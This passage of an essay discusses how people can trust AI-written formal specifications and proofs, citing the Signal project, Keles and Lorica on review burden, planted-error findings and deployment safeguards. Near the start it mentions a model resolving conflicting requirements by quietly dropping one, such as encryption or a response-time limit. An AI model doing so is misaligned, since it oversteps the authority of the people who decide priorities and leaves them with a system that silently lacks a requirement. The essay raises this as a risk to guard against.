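Checklists can't include every rule of a particular business, and the answers to a checklist may conflict. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* gives the example of a strict limit on response time and a requirement to encrypt every request. If the system can't meet both, someone with authority has to choose which takes priority, and a model shouldn't settle the conflict by dropping one.

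Experts can judge a specification as a whole, but they have too much to read. In the Signal project, a human-guided agent wrote the specifications, and the prover agents had to prove exactly what had been approved. Chaudhuri and colleagues report about 6.5 million lines of proof, which no one needs to read because Lean checks them, and about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions that people have to trust. Reading those 26,000 lines at a hundred lines an hour would take 260 hours. Other projects can reuse the processor description, which spreads some of the reading across them.

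Keles argues that people used to trust projects such as seL4 partly because the researchers' reputations were at stake, reviewers examined the work closely, and others built on it. He adds that even these systems had bugs. He guesses that AI may have increased the volume of "formally verified" software a thousandfold. If he is even roughly right, most new specifications will never get that kind of attention.

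To use an expert's limited time well, it seems sensible to have them write down the requirements they expect before they see the model's list. Otherwise they are likely to check the clauses in front of them, which the planted-error experiment suggests finds few omissions. Lorica also recommends requiring the model to list the assumptions it added, the requirements it changed and the ambiguities it left unresolved. That list gives a less expert reviewer something specific to question, but it covers only what the model noticed.

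Some requirements will become apparent only when the software is in use, especially for software such as user interfaces, where Keles doubts that a single notion of correctness exists. Lorica therefore suggests limited deployments and the ability to reverse important actions. When something goes wrong, the team should find out whether the code violated the specification, the specification lacked a requirement, or the environment differed from what the proof assumed. If the specification lacked a requirement, fixing only the code leaves the specification incomplete, and a later version can fail in the same way and still pass verification.
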